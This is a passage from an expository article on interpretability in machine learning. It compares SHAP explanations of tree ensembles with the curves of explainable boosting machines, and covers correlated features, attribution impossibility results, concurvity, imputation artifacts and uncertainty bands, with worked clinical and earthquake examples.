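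In a model with no interactions, only fᵢ remains, which is the centred shape function of a GAM. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this by training an EBM without pair terms on census data about travel and explaining it with KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP that works on any model. For the feature they plotted, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the EBM's curve, including at its jumps. Bordt and von Luxburg also proved that SHAP interaction values recover models whose interactions involve at most two features, as an ordinary EBM's do.

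If an ensemble were additive, a full set of SHAP plots would show the same curves as a GAM over the range of the data. The two approaches differ only where interactions affect the predictions, and vertical scatter in a SHAP plot is a sign of such interactions.

Tree ensembles can contain a lot of interaction between features. Bordt and von Luxburg measured interaction as the average number of features per effect, giving larger effects more weight. The additive model above would score 1 and the joint model 1.33. On the datasets they studied, the amount of interaction varied widely between types of model, and a random forest that predicted income relied on interactions among many features at once. A nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar past cases, had a great deal of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the GAM. So even where boosted trees predict no better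 than an EBM, they may contain interactions that blur their SHAP plots.

### What "missing" means when features are correlated

Fever and cough were independent in these examples, but real measurements rarely are. Computing a Shapley value requires the model's expected output given only some of the features. When features are correlated, that expected output depends on how the remaining features are treated.

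Suppose a model outputs 1 if urea nitrogen is high and 0 otherwise, and ignores creatinine. Half the patients have high urea nitrogen, half have high creatinine, and the two agree in 90% of patients. For a patient with high values of both, the Shapley values are:

| Treatment of a missing feature | Urea nitrogen | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| Observational: infer it from the known features | 0.3 | 0.2 |
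| Interventional: draw it from patients at random | 0.5 | 0 |

Under the observational definition, learning that creatinine is high raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, so creatinine gets credit even though the model never uses it. This would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses race. The interventional definition avoids that problem, but it runs the model on artificial patients, some with combinations of values that hardly ever occur. An ensemble's output for such patients may depend largely on chance in training. SHAP also recovers a GAM's curves under the interventional definition however correlated the features are, but under the observational definition it does so only if they are independent.

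TreeSHAP has two common settings. The path-dependent setting is the method described earlier, which weights a tree's branches by the share of training patients who took each one. The interventional setting uses a set of background patients instead. To see the difference, take the joint model again, but suppose that 80% of patients with a fever have a cough, compared with 20% of those without. The tree splits on fever first. For a patient with both symptoms:

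| TreeSHAP setting | Baseline | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Interventional | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both rows add up to 1. If the tree had split on cough first, the path-dependent values would be swapped, although no patient's prediction would change. These values therefore depend partly on the order of the tree's splits. Averaging over hundreds of trees may reduce this dependence, but isn't guaranteed to. A study that reports TreeSHAP values should state which setting it used, because readers can't tell from the plots.

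Correlated features also cause a problem that no choice of setting can fix. Suppose a hospital retrains its model, and the new one is equally accurate but relies on creatinine where the old one relied on urea nitrogen. A feature ranking has to change to be faithful to both models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (strongly correlated). The core argument takes four lines and needs only the existence of different models that fit about equally well, as in Rudin's Rashomon set. An unstable SHAP ranking may therefore correctly describe an unstable choice of model. One option is to give up completeness and report the two features as tied.

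### A feature that settles the prediction but scores zero

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang object to SHAP on logical grounds. They look for the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature in none of these sets is irrelevant to that prediction, and they argue that it shouldn't rank above a relevant one.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes/no features, A and B. If A is present, the output is 1. If A is absent, the output is 1.5 with B and −0.5 without it. When both are present, A alone guarantees the output of 1, and removing B would not change it. Yet if all four combinations are equally common, A has a SHAP value of 0 in this case and B has 0.25.

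The average output is 0.75. Revealing A first raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1, but revealing A after B lowers it by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel. In Bordt and von Luxburg's terms, A has a main effect of 0.25, and its half of the −0.5 interaction with B is −0.25, so the two sum to zero.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, examined all 65,534 models that give a yes/no output from four yes/no features, leaving out the two whose output never changes. They tested each model on all 16 possible inputs. In 1.9% of the models, an irrelevant feature had the largest Shapley value on at least one input. In 62%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on at least one input. As shares of individual predictions, the figures are about 0.16% and 10%. Marques-Silva and Huang concluded that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally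 flawed".

One reply is that relevance and average contribution are different. B's value of 0.25 correctly reflects that, before anything else is known, learning that B is present raises the expected output. Marques-Silva and Huang point out that supporters of Shapley values had promised more. Strumbelj and Kononenko wrote in 2010 that the contributions would reflect any effect the features might have on the output. That criticism of the promise is fair, but it doesn't make the Shapley values incorrect as averages.

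The percentages are also weak evidence about clinical models. Most of the 65,534 models are arbitrary patterns in which a feature raises the output with some values of the other features and lowers it with others, whereas trained risk models are usually more regular. When the output is a probability, almost any feature can change it slightly, so someone has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. Létoffé and colleagues include a threshold for this purpose.

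The same group has since narrowed its objection to the use of expected output as v(S), the value of a set of known features, and keeps Shapley's rule for dividing the credit. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes other choices of v(S) and a simple modification to the SHAP software. For example, v(S) could be 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the two-feature example, A would then score 1 and B would score 0. Such scores are better for finding which features guarantee a prediction, but they wouldn't give a doctor contributions that add up to the patient's risk.

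### A positive value does not mean that more is worse

A single SHAP value can mislead even when a model has no interactions. In the intensive-care data that Lengerich and colleagues studied, risk peaked at creatinine levels between 3 and 5 mg/dL and then fell steeply. A patient just past the peak could still have well above average risk and a positive SHAP value for creatinine, although a further rise in creatinine would lower the prediction. A single bar in an EBM's chart for a patient has the same limitation, but the user can check it against the full curve.

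Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem about this weakness in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. Complete means that the values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, and linear means that the method treats the parts of an additive model separately. If the class of possible models is flexible enough, then for any SHAP value of a feature and any behaviour of the model near the patient, some model in the class has both.

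Suppose someone sees only the SHAP value and has to judge whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. Let sensitivity be the chance of a correct answer when the output rises, and specificity the chance when it falls, each for the least favourable model. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so SHAP is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. Nor is it guaranteed to do better than guessing at judging whether the output depends on the feature at all near that patient. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. The theorem rules out that inference unless the researchers know more about the model.

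A worst case may be rare in practice, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Taking 20 test cases at a time, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range to see how the output changed. In almost all the experiments, SHAP was close to random guessing. On tabular data, LIME and methods based on the network's gradient (its slope at the given point) sometimes did much better, but not reliably.

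None of these models was a tree ensemble, and the proof uses functions made of sloping lines, whereas trees produce steps. This difference probably does little to exempt tree ensembles from the theorem, because an ensemble can fit almost any pattern of steps. The steps also make one of the better alternatives useless, since it relies on slopes and a step function has a slope of zero nearly everywhere. But the theorem concerns what someone can infer from one patient's SHAP values. It doesn't apply to a plot of thousands of patients, from which a reader can often see where a curve turns.

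### When explanation methods disagree

Practitioners often explain a model with several methods and often get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had encountered this. Most counted it as a disagreement if two methods produced different top features, ranked features differently or gave a feature opposite signs.

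The researchers turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of one method's top k features that are also in the other's top k. They applied the measures to several kinds of model, including random forests and boosted trees, trained on COMPAS scores with seven features and on German loan records with twenty. The explanation methods tended to disagree more on the loan data, perhaps because there were more features to rank. For the tree ensembles, they could compare only LIME with KernelSHAP, because the other four methods need gradients. Sampling error in SHAP did not cause the disagreement on the COMPAS data, because seven features form only 128 sets and the software evaluated all of them.

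Some of this disagreement is harmless, because LIME's weights are slopes, while a SHAP value also depends on how far the patient is from the average. If a model's output rises steadily with age, a patient of average age has a positive LIME weight for age and a SHAP value of zero, and both are correct. Nearly all of the data scientists knew that the numbers were not comparable, but they still expected the same features to rank highest. Because the two methods measure different things, their top features can differ even when both are correct.

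The way people settle disagreements between explanations is more worrying. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 practitioners had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as preferring a well-documented package, and five had no way of deciding. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. When shown conflicting explanations, people commonly chose one because it fitted their intuition. That defeats the purpose of looking for faults, because the asthma pattern was counterintuitive and an explanation that hid it would have seemed more sensible.

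*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more, letting the developer control how much they disagree. It treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. Greater agreement would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both leave out the same interaction. People can also deliberately build models for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

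### An explanation of the wrong model

These problems arise even when the explanation is computed for the model that makes the predictions, and in published studies sometimes it isn't. In *Predicting Hungry Bone Syndrome with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Baloi, Sandesc and colleagues (2026) studied 90 dialysis patients in Romania who had surgery on overactive parathyroid glands. After surgery, 41 of them developed hungry bone syndrome, in which the bones take up so much calcium that the level in the blood stays dangerously low. The team trained eight kinds of model on 24 features, as well as a logistic regression on a single blood test, alkaline phosphatase (ALP), a marker of bone turnover.

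| Model | AUC in cross-validation | Role in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on ALP alone | 0.958 | Comparison |
| LASSO (logistic regression that drops weak features) | 0.941 | One of the eight |
| Random forest | 0.933 | Main model |
| XGBoost, carefully tuned | 0.927 | One of the eight |
| XGBoost, default settings | Not reported | Explained with SHAP |

With so few patients, chance could easily explain the differences in AUC. The last row shows a problem with the SHAP values, which describe a third model, fitted to all 90 patients, rather than the main model or the XGBoost model that the team had tested. TreeSHAP would have worked on the random forest, but Baloi and colleagues say they chose XGBoost because it makes interactions easier to separate. They warn that the sizes of the SHAP values may not carry over to the other models. They also say XGBoost with default settings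 readily overfits a dataset like theirs, which is why they tuned the version they tested.

How much this matters depends on the finding. ALP had an average SHAP value about 6.5 times that of the next feature, creatinine. The two also ranked first and second by permutation importance in the random forest itself. ALP also predicted very well on its own, so its dominance hardly depends on SHAP. The study's more novel finding, that removing all the parathyroid tissue strengthens the effect of ALP, has much less support. It comes largely from SHAP plots of the untested model, and could be noise that this model learned from 90 patients.

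The team then used the SHAP ranking to design a bedside score from 0 to 9. Its AUC was 0.883 in the same patients they used to derive it, lower than that of ALP alone. The score gives up to two points for parathyroid hormone, although patients with similar ALP had almost the same risk whether their hormone level was above or below 2,000 pg/mL. In this study, the simplest readable model predicted at least as well as any of the others and needed no separate explanation.

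### Testing an explanation for its purpose

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then, where possible, running the model to find out. To check whether a feature affects a patient's prediction, one can try n random values of it near the patient's own. If a change of at least ε occurs somewhere within a distance δ, and the output can't change faster than L times the feature, the chance of detecting the effect is

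1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features change together, and the example with ten features takes about 20,000.

Tree ensembles don't meet the condition on L because their outputs jump. But the jumps can occur only at the trees' cut points, which anyone with access to the model can list. An ensemble of 500 trees with 64 leaves each has 31,500 cuts, or on average about 685 for each of 46 features. Running the model about 700 times would therefore trace exactly how one patient's prediction depends on one feature, without SHAP. A hospital that wants to show doctors what would change a prediction should probably show them this curve. If it prefers to show SHAP values, it can use these curves to count how often a positive value goes with a rising prediction.

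Reviewers who read SHAP plots as if they were a GAM's curves need a different test, one that measures how much of the ensemble's behaviour the curves reproduce. In the joint model with independent symptoms, the two main effects account for two-thirds of the variance in the output and the interaction for the rest, so the curves alone would describe the model poorly. The hospital could set a minimum in advance, such as 95% on new patients. If an ensemble passes, however, Rudin's objection applies, and the hospital could use the curves instead of the ensemble.

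Researchers who rank risk factors should check whether the order stays the same after they retrain the model, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, and after they change the TreeSHAP setting. If two correlated features keep swapping places, the researchers should report them together.

Finding unknown faults is the hardest purpose to test, because nobody has a list of the faults to check against. Researchers could instead plant a fault by altering a copy of the pneumonia records so that a harmless condition appears to protect only patients over 80 with a normal temperature. They would train an ensemble on the copy and give doctors its SHAP plots without saying what is wrong. Other doctors would get plots from an ensemble trained on the unaltered records, to show how often people report faults that nobody planted. Repeating the test with an EBM would show whether it had learned the fault, and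 whether doctors find such a fault more easily in the EBM or in the ensemble's SHAP plots.

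## Whether an EBM's curves can be taken at face value

An EBM's curves describe the model exactly, because they are the model. But a doctor who sees the curve for urea nitrogen climb between 30 and 40 mg/dL will probably draw a conclusion about patients. Confounding by treatment is only one way an exact curve can mislead that doctor. Caruana and colleagues advised caution about such conclusions in 2015, noting that adding or removing features and retraining would change some of the other graphs. They also could not yet tell which fine details were real and which came from overfitting or correlated features.

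### One effect, many pairs of curves

Suppose a hospital measures urea nitrogen on arrival and again the next morning, and a GAM has a yes/no feature for each reading, high or not. The readings agree for 98% of patients, and a high level adds 0.60 to the log-odds of death. Leaving out the centring, the model could divide that 0.60 in many ways:

| Arrival term | Morning term | Both high | Only arrival high | Only morning high |
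|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.40 |

All three versions make the same prediction for 980 of every 1,000 patients. They differ only on the other 20, and at the pneumonia death rate about two of those would die, far too few to show which version predicts best. Yet a doctor reading the last version would conclude that a high morning reading protects patients.

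Statisticians call this problem concurvity. It arises when a sum of functions of the other features closely matches some function of one feature. With two features, if h₁(x₁) ≈ h₂(x₂) for every patient, then for any number Δ

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) ≈ [f₁(x₁) + Δh₁(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − Δh₂(x₂)]

Changing Δ alters the curves but hardly affects the predictions. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) point out in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that centring the curves, as EBMs do, doesn't determine Δ.

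A table of correlations may not reveal the problem. One column might record how far a patient's sodium is above or below normal, and another the size of that gap regardless of direction. If high and low readings are equally common, the two columns have a correlation of zero, although the first completely determines the second. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, trained an additive neural network on artificial data of this kind. The two features were uncorrelated, but the outputs of their curves had a correlation of 0.92.

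Siems and colleagues proposed a penalty on the average correlation between the curves' outputs, which reduced concurvity with little loss of accuracy. When two features were identical, the penalised network assigned the whole effect to one of them at random. When their correlation was 0.9, the effect more often went to the feature that drove the outcome. The penalty works only on models that gradient descent can train, so it doesn't apply to an EBM's trees.

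A tidier model may still give only one of several possible accounts. Zhang and colleagues tested an artificial example in which the outcome depended directly on three features, while a fourth had no direct effect but largely determined one of the three. Replacing the feature it determined with the fourth raised the typical error from 0.528 to 0.539, where random noise alone would give 0.5, so someone who saw only the second model would have had little reason to doubt it.

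An EBM that visits its features in rotation tends to split a shared effect evenly among them, so opposing curves like those in the last row of the table are unlikely. But an even split makes one strong effect look like several moderate ones. For a patient with a 93% risk in the 2015 readmission model, the top four terms were the number of hospital admissions ever and in the last twelve, six and three months. They added 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 to the log-odds. It makes more sense to conclude that frequent admission added about 1.1 in total than to ask which period matters most.

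Tree ensembles have the same problem, because their trees can split on either of two similar columns. How SHAP divides credit between the columns also depends on the method chosen for handling missing features.

### Equally accurate GAMs that disagree

Different ways of fitting a GAM can produce different graphs, even with the same features. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, co-written by Caruana, compared several methods on ten datasets. One was XGBoost limited to single-split trees, which makes it a GAM. Another, FLAM, penalises jumps between neighbouring values and so favours flat stretches.

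Three of the models predicted reoffending among criminal defendants in Florida with AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745. The spline model showed a strong effect of race, while a greedy version of the EBM, which always grows its next tree on the most useful feature, showed almost none. Predicted risk rose strongly with length of stay in the spline model but not at all in FLAM. Accuracy gives no basis for choosing between these conflicting effects.

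The researchers therefore tested how well each method recovers patterns in the data. On the real datasets, they retrained each method on random halves of the training data and averaged the predictions. Averaging removes much of the chance variation, so the remaining error comes mostly from noise in the outcomes and from patterns the method consistently misses.

In another test, they fitted five kinds of model to real data and used each fitted model to generate new outcomes, so the true curves were known. They scored each method on how closely it recovered those curves, from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best, and kept its lowest score across the five generating models. The last column below adds up ranks on six measures, so lower is better.

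| Method | Average AUC | Worst-case recovery of known curves | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.866 | 38 | 12.5 |
| XGBoost with single splits | 0.866 | 52 | 13 |
| FLAM | 0.864 | 54 | 17 |
| Splines | 0.865 | 35 | 22 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 20 | 25.5 |

The researchers recommend tree-based GAMs, and the table supports that. It gives less support to the EBM, which came well behind FLAM and single-split XGBoost at recovering known curves. The EBM's narrow overall lead depends on a measure that gives higher scores to models that spread their predictions over many features. Without that measure, the totals are 9 for XGBoost, 11.5 for the EBM and 12 for FLAM. Rudin, who prefers sparse models, might well have given the higher scores to models that rely on fewer features.

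The team rewarded the use of many features because a model that shows no effect of race may have absorbed it into correlated features, where nobody will notice it. Greedy fitting can also neglect features that matter only to small groups. On census income data, the greedy EBM's prediction loss was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was listed as "other". The study's ordinary EBM visited its features in turn, whereas the current software takes mostly greedy steps by default, so graphs from the current software may hide more than the study suggests. Ordinary boosted trees are also greedy, so a SHAP plot that shows no effect of race may be just as misleading.

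Each method also tended to produce the kind of curve it was built to produce. When the true curve for systolic blood pressure was smooth, the EBM and XGBoost still showed an abrupt jump at 225 mm Hg. In the original records, the EBM's risk curve dipped near 175, 200 and 225, and the researchers attributed these dips to treatment thresholds. They may be right, but a jump in an EBM's curve is not enough to establish that.

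Later work tries to map the disagreement instead of picking a winner. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, describe a GAM by a list ω of the heights of all its steps. They count a model as good if its loss stays below a chosen limit, and approximate the set of good models by an ellipsoid:

(ω − ω_c)ᵀ Q (ω − ω_c) ≤ 1

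The centre is ω_c, and the matrix Q describes how far the heights can move, separately or together, before the loss becomes too high. The algorithm can then find the lowest and highest importance a feature has in any good model. For the two urea nitrogen readings, the lowest importance of each would be about zero, because either can replace the other. To check a sudden jump, a researcher can draw many models from the set and count how many contain it.

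Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend giving experts several good models. This is sound advice, but it gives the experts more graphs to read, and an error in the data can produce the same false jump in every model.

### Curves that show how the data were recorded

The pneumonia database had recorded normal heart rates as zero. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) report an EBM that gave a heart rate of zero a score of −0.04 but gave +0.22 to the whole range from 38 to 125 beats per minute, where there were no recorded values. If another hospital entered the actual value for a normal pulse of 80, the model would predict odds of death about 30% higher than if it had been recorded as zero.

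An editor can repair this fault by giving the empty range about the same score as zero. Replacing missing values with an average can cause damage that editing can't fix. In the intensive-care data, 60% of patients had no P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Doctors often skip the test when a patient's oxygen looks fine. Someone had filled in the missing ratios with the average of the measured ones, 323.6, although the ratio for healthy lungs is around 1,000.

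The EBM's curve therefore had a deep dip at 323. That low risk score was accurate for the healthy patients whose missing values had been filled in, but wrong for patients with impaired lungs whose measured value really was 323. No single score can be accurate for both groups, because they have the same value. Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing values their own code instead. The EBM software now handles missing values separately, but that helps only if nobody has filled them in beforehand.

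More sophisticated ways of filling in missing values did worse. Chen and colleagues tried predicting them with random forests and averaging the values of similar patients. Both methods filled in P/F ratios well below 1,000, probably because they could learn only from patients whose doctors had ordered the test. This lowered the predicted risk of truly ill patients over a wide range of ratios, from 0 to 800, without producing one obvious dip that would reveal the problem. To detect missing values filled in with a feature's average, the team built a tool that looks for an unusually sharp bend in the curve at that average. It flagged four of the 13 continuous features.

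*Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2024) presents M-GAM, a model that avoids filling in missing values. It adds yes/no features for whether a value is missing and lets these interact with other features, while a penalty limits the number of terms. M-GAM was at least as accurate as earlier methods and much simpler.

Chen and colleagues expect boosted trees, random forests and neural networks to learn much the same faults from such data. A SHAP plot of the P/F ratio would probably show the dip, since 60% of the dots would be there. The gap in heart rates is harder to find with SHAP, because the plot has dots only where there are patients. The EBM's curve extends across the gap, so a reader can see the danger before a patient with a normal pulse arrives. A partial dependence plot of the ensemble could also show the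 danger if it included heart rates in the gap.

### What the error bands leave out

The bands around an EBM's curves, which look like confidence intervals, show how much the curve varies among the 14 versions of the model, each trained on a random 85% of the patients. Any two versions share most of their patients, so they resemble each other more than models trained on separate groups of patients would.

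A plain average shows how much this matters. For n patients whose outcomes have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average is σ/√n. Among random 85% subsets of the same patients, the averages vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.15 / 0.85) × σ/√n ≈ 0.42 × σ/√n

A band of one such standard deviation on either side contains the true average about 33% of the time, compared with 68% for a proper standard error. A boosted curve is more complicated than an average, but the overlap between versions narrows its band too. Caruana and colleagues called their bands "pseudo-errorbars" and drew them wide because bagging is known to understate the uncertainty of complex models.

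The bands also leave out errors that all the versions share. If each version splits the effect of two identical columns evenly, both curves get narrow bands even though the split is arbitrary. The false dip at a P/F ratio of 323 would have a narrow band as well, since it comes from more than half the patients.

Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, change the training so that proper intervals become possible. Ordinary boosting adds each new tree t to the curve f. Their method takes a running average instead:

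ordinary boosting: f ← f + λt

averaged boosting, round b: f ← ((b − 1)/b) f + (λ/b) t

With averaging, the curve settles down as the rounds continue, and its height at any point approaches a weighted sum of the patients' outcomes. If the weights are r₁, r₂ and so on, and each outcome has independent noise with standard deviation σ, a 95% confidence interval for the height is

f ± 1.96 σ √(r₁² + r₂² + …)

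Averaging also shrinks the curve, by half when λ = 1, so the simplest version has to scale the curve and its interval back up. Another version avoids the shrinkage by ignoring a feature's earlier trees when fitting that feature's next tree. Because the software groups patients into bins, the time to compute an interval doesn't depend on the number of patients. The same theory also provides a test of whether a feature matters at all.

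The guarantees require several assumptions:

- The outcome is a number, and it really is a sum of one-feature curves plus noise of constant size.
- The true curves have no abrupt jumps, and the data have no empty regions.
- The position of a tree's cuts does not depend on the outcomes that set the height of its steps.
- The features do not overlap too much.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful in medicine. Treatment thresholds can cause jumps, and the pneumonia data had a gap in heart rates. Fang and colleagues leave yes/no outcomes such as death to future work. The simplest version of their method, when it trains quickly, needs features with essentially no overlap. The other version allows some, but for p features the overlap between any two must stay below 1/(p − 1), where 1 means complete overlap. For the 46 pneumonia features, the limit would be about 0.02, which urea nitrogen and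 creatinine would probably exceed. Fang and colleagues found this assumption plausible in their own checks, and their intervals often worked well when the assumptions did not strictly hold.

They tested the method on artificial data with 1,000 cases, where the intervals should have contained the right value 95% of the time:

| Features | Coverage, retrained EBMs | Coverage, new method | Error, EBM | Error, new method |
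|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 95% | 0.514 | 0.661 |
| 10 | 37% | 95% | 0.537 | 0.788 |
| 15 | 45% | 95% | 0.563 | 0.900 |
| 20 | 51% | 95% | 0.583 | 1.004 |

The retrained EBMs used 250 resamples of the data. Their intervals had poor coverage, but those intervals are for whole predictions, not single curves. The sizes of the errors also suggest that the test counted how often an interval contained the actual outcome, including noise. Retraining measures only how much the model varies, so its intervals would fail such a test even if they captured that variation perfectly. The new method's error here is also 29% higher than the EBM's with five features and 72% higher with twenty. The method is promising, but hospitals can't yet use it to put reliable bands on a mortality model.

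Explaining a tree ensemble after the fact does not avoid this problem. A plot of TreeSHAP values describes one trained ensemble and usually has no uncertainty band. Retraining the ensemble on resampled patients would give a rough idea of the uncertainty, with the same weaknesses as for an EBM.

### Too many graphs to read

Reading all 4,456 terms of the readmission model would take more than twelve hours at ten seconds a graph. Caruana and colleagues said they would show every term of a model with fewer than 100 terms, but for this one they showed only the top six for each of three patients. Six terms worked fairly well as an explanation for the two patients at very high risk. The third patient had a typical risk of 8.7%, and the top six terms added only 0.20 to the log-odds, so most of the explanation was in the other terms. The team estimated that fewer than 100 terms often matter for a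 given patient, which is still a lot for a doctor to read.

One remedy is to train the full EBM and then remove terms. Dahlmann, Greenwell and Dhoble (2023), in *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, multiply each finished curve fⱼ by a weight βⱼ and choose the weights to minimise

prediction error + λ Σ βⱼ, with every βⱼ ≥ 0

The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, which removes those terms from the model. The weights can't be negative, because that would turn a curve upside down. On records of 1,822 people with the nerve disease ALS, the penalty cut a model of how fast patients decline from 379 terms to 19, with little change in error. The researchers chose the penalty using the same patients they tested the model on, so the result may look slightly better than it is.

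Fewer terms did not make every feature easier to read. Ten of the 19 terms were pairs, and all ten involved a feature called Onset.Delta, which no longer had its own curve. A reader would have to piece together its effect from ten heat maps. Cutting terms can also hide effects on small groups, as happened with the greedy EBM, so anyone who prunes a clinical model should compare its errors in those groups before and after.

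Size is also a problem when explaining tree ensembles after the fact. A full set of SHAP plots for the readmission data could have up to 3,956 graphs before any interactions, though boosted trees can ignore useless columns. An EBM isn't necessarily the smaller model. On the real datasets Krishnamoorthy used, the XGBoost models averaged 1,674 leaves and the EBMs averaged 2,278 table cells, although the cells can at least be read as curves.

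### What it costs to make a curve plausible

When experts know that risk should only rise with a feature, they can require a monotonic curve, one that never falls. The ellipsoid of Zhong and colleagues can be used to check how much accuracy this loses. The algorithm looks for the model closest to the ellipsoid's centre whose curve for that feature never falls. If such a model lies inside the ellipsoid, the constraint reduces accuracy by no more than the researcher has already accepted. The other curves can adjust at the same time, which doesn't happen when someone redraws one graph by hand.

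Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, redrew curves of an EBM after training it. Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of ground that an earthquake has turned partly liquid. The EBM used data on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, to predict where spreading had occurred. Shallow groundwater should make spreading more likely, but the model lowered the predicted risk where the water was less than 0.7 metres down. Only 21 training sites had water that shallow, and two of them had spread. The model also lowered the predicted risk for the strongest shaking combined with shallow water. It based this on 35 sites, two of which had spread.

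For groundwater and shaking, the team fitted smooth monotonic curves to the parts of the old curves that made physical sense. For distance from the river they drew a single step, because ground beside a riverbank has room to move. They also replaced the parts of three heat maps that differed most from what the new curves implied.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.84 | 0.92 |
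| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| EBM as trained | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| EBM after correction | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The corrections lowered the AUC by 0.08, twice the gap between the original EBM and XGBoost, though Hsiao and colleagues call the loss of accuracy acceptable. On the test sites, the corrections fixed 56 wrong predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong, mostly by predicting spreading where there had been none. Some loss was likely, since the test sites came from the same earthquake as the training data. The corrected model might do better in a future earthquake, but Hsiao and colleagues didn't test that.

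The implausible curves may also have contained useful information. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that the wet sites did not spread because of their soil, which the data did not include. The original EBM seems to have used groundwater and shaking as rough substitutes for soil type. One site, 90 metres from the river, had strong shaking but no spreading. The original model predicted this correctly, though its reason was physically implausible. The corrected model reasoned more plausibly but wrongly predicted spreading. Adding soil type to the data would be better than relying on either set of curves.

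The random forest and XGBoost had learned the same kind of error. SHAP plots showed that strong shaking often lowered their predictions, so post-hoc explanation was enough to find it. Boosted-tree packages also allow monotonic constraints during training, but a finished ensemble has no groundwater curve that the researchers could have redrawn.
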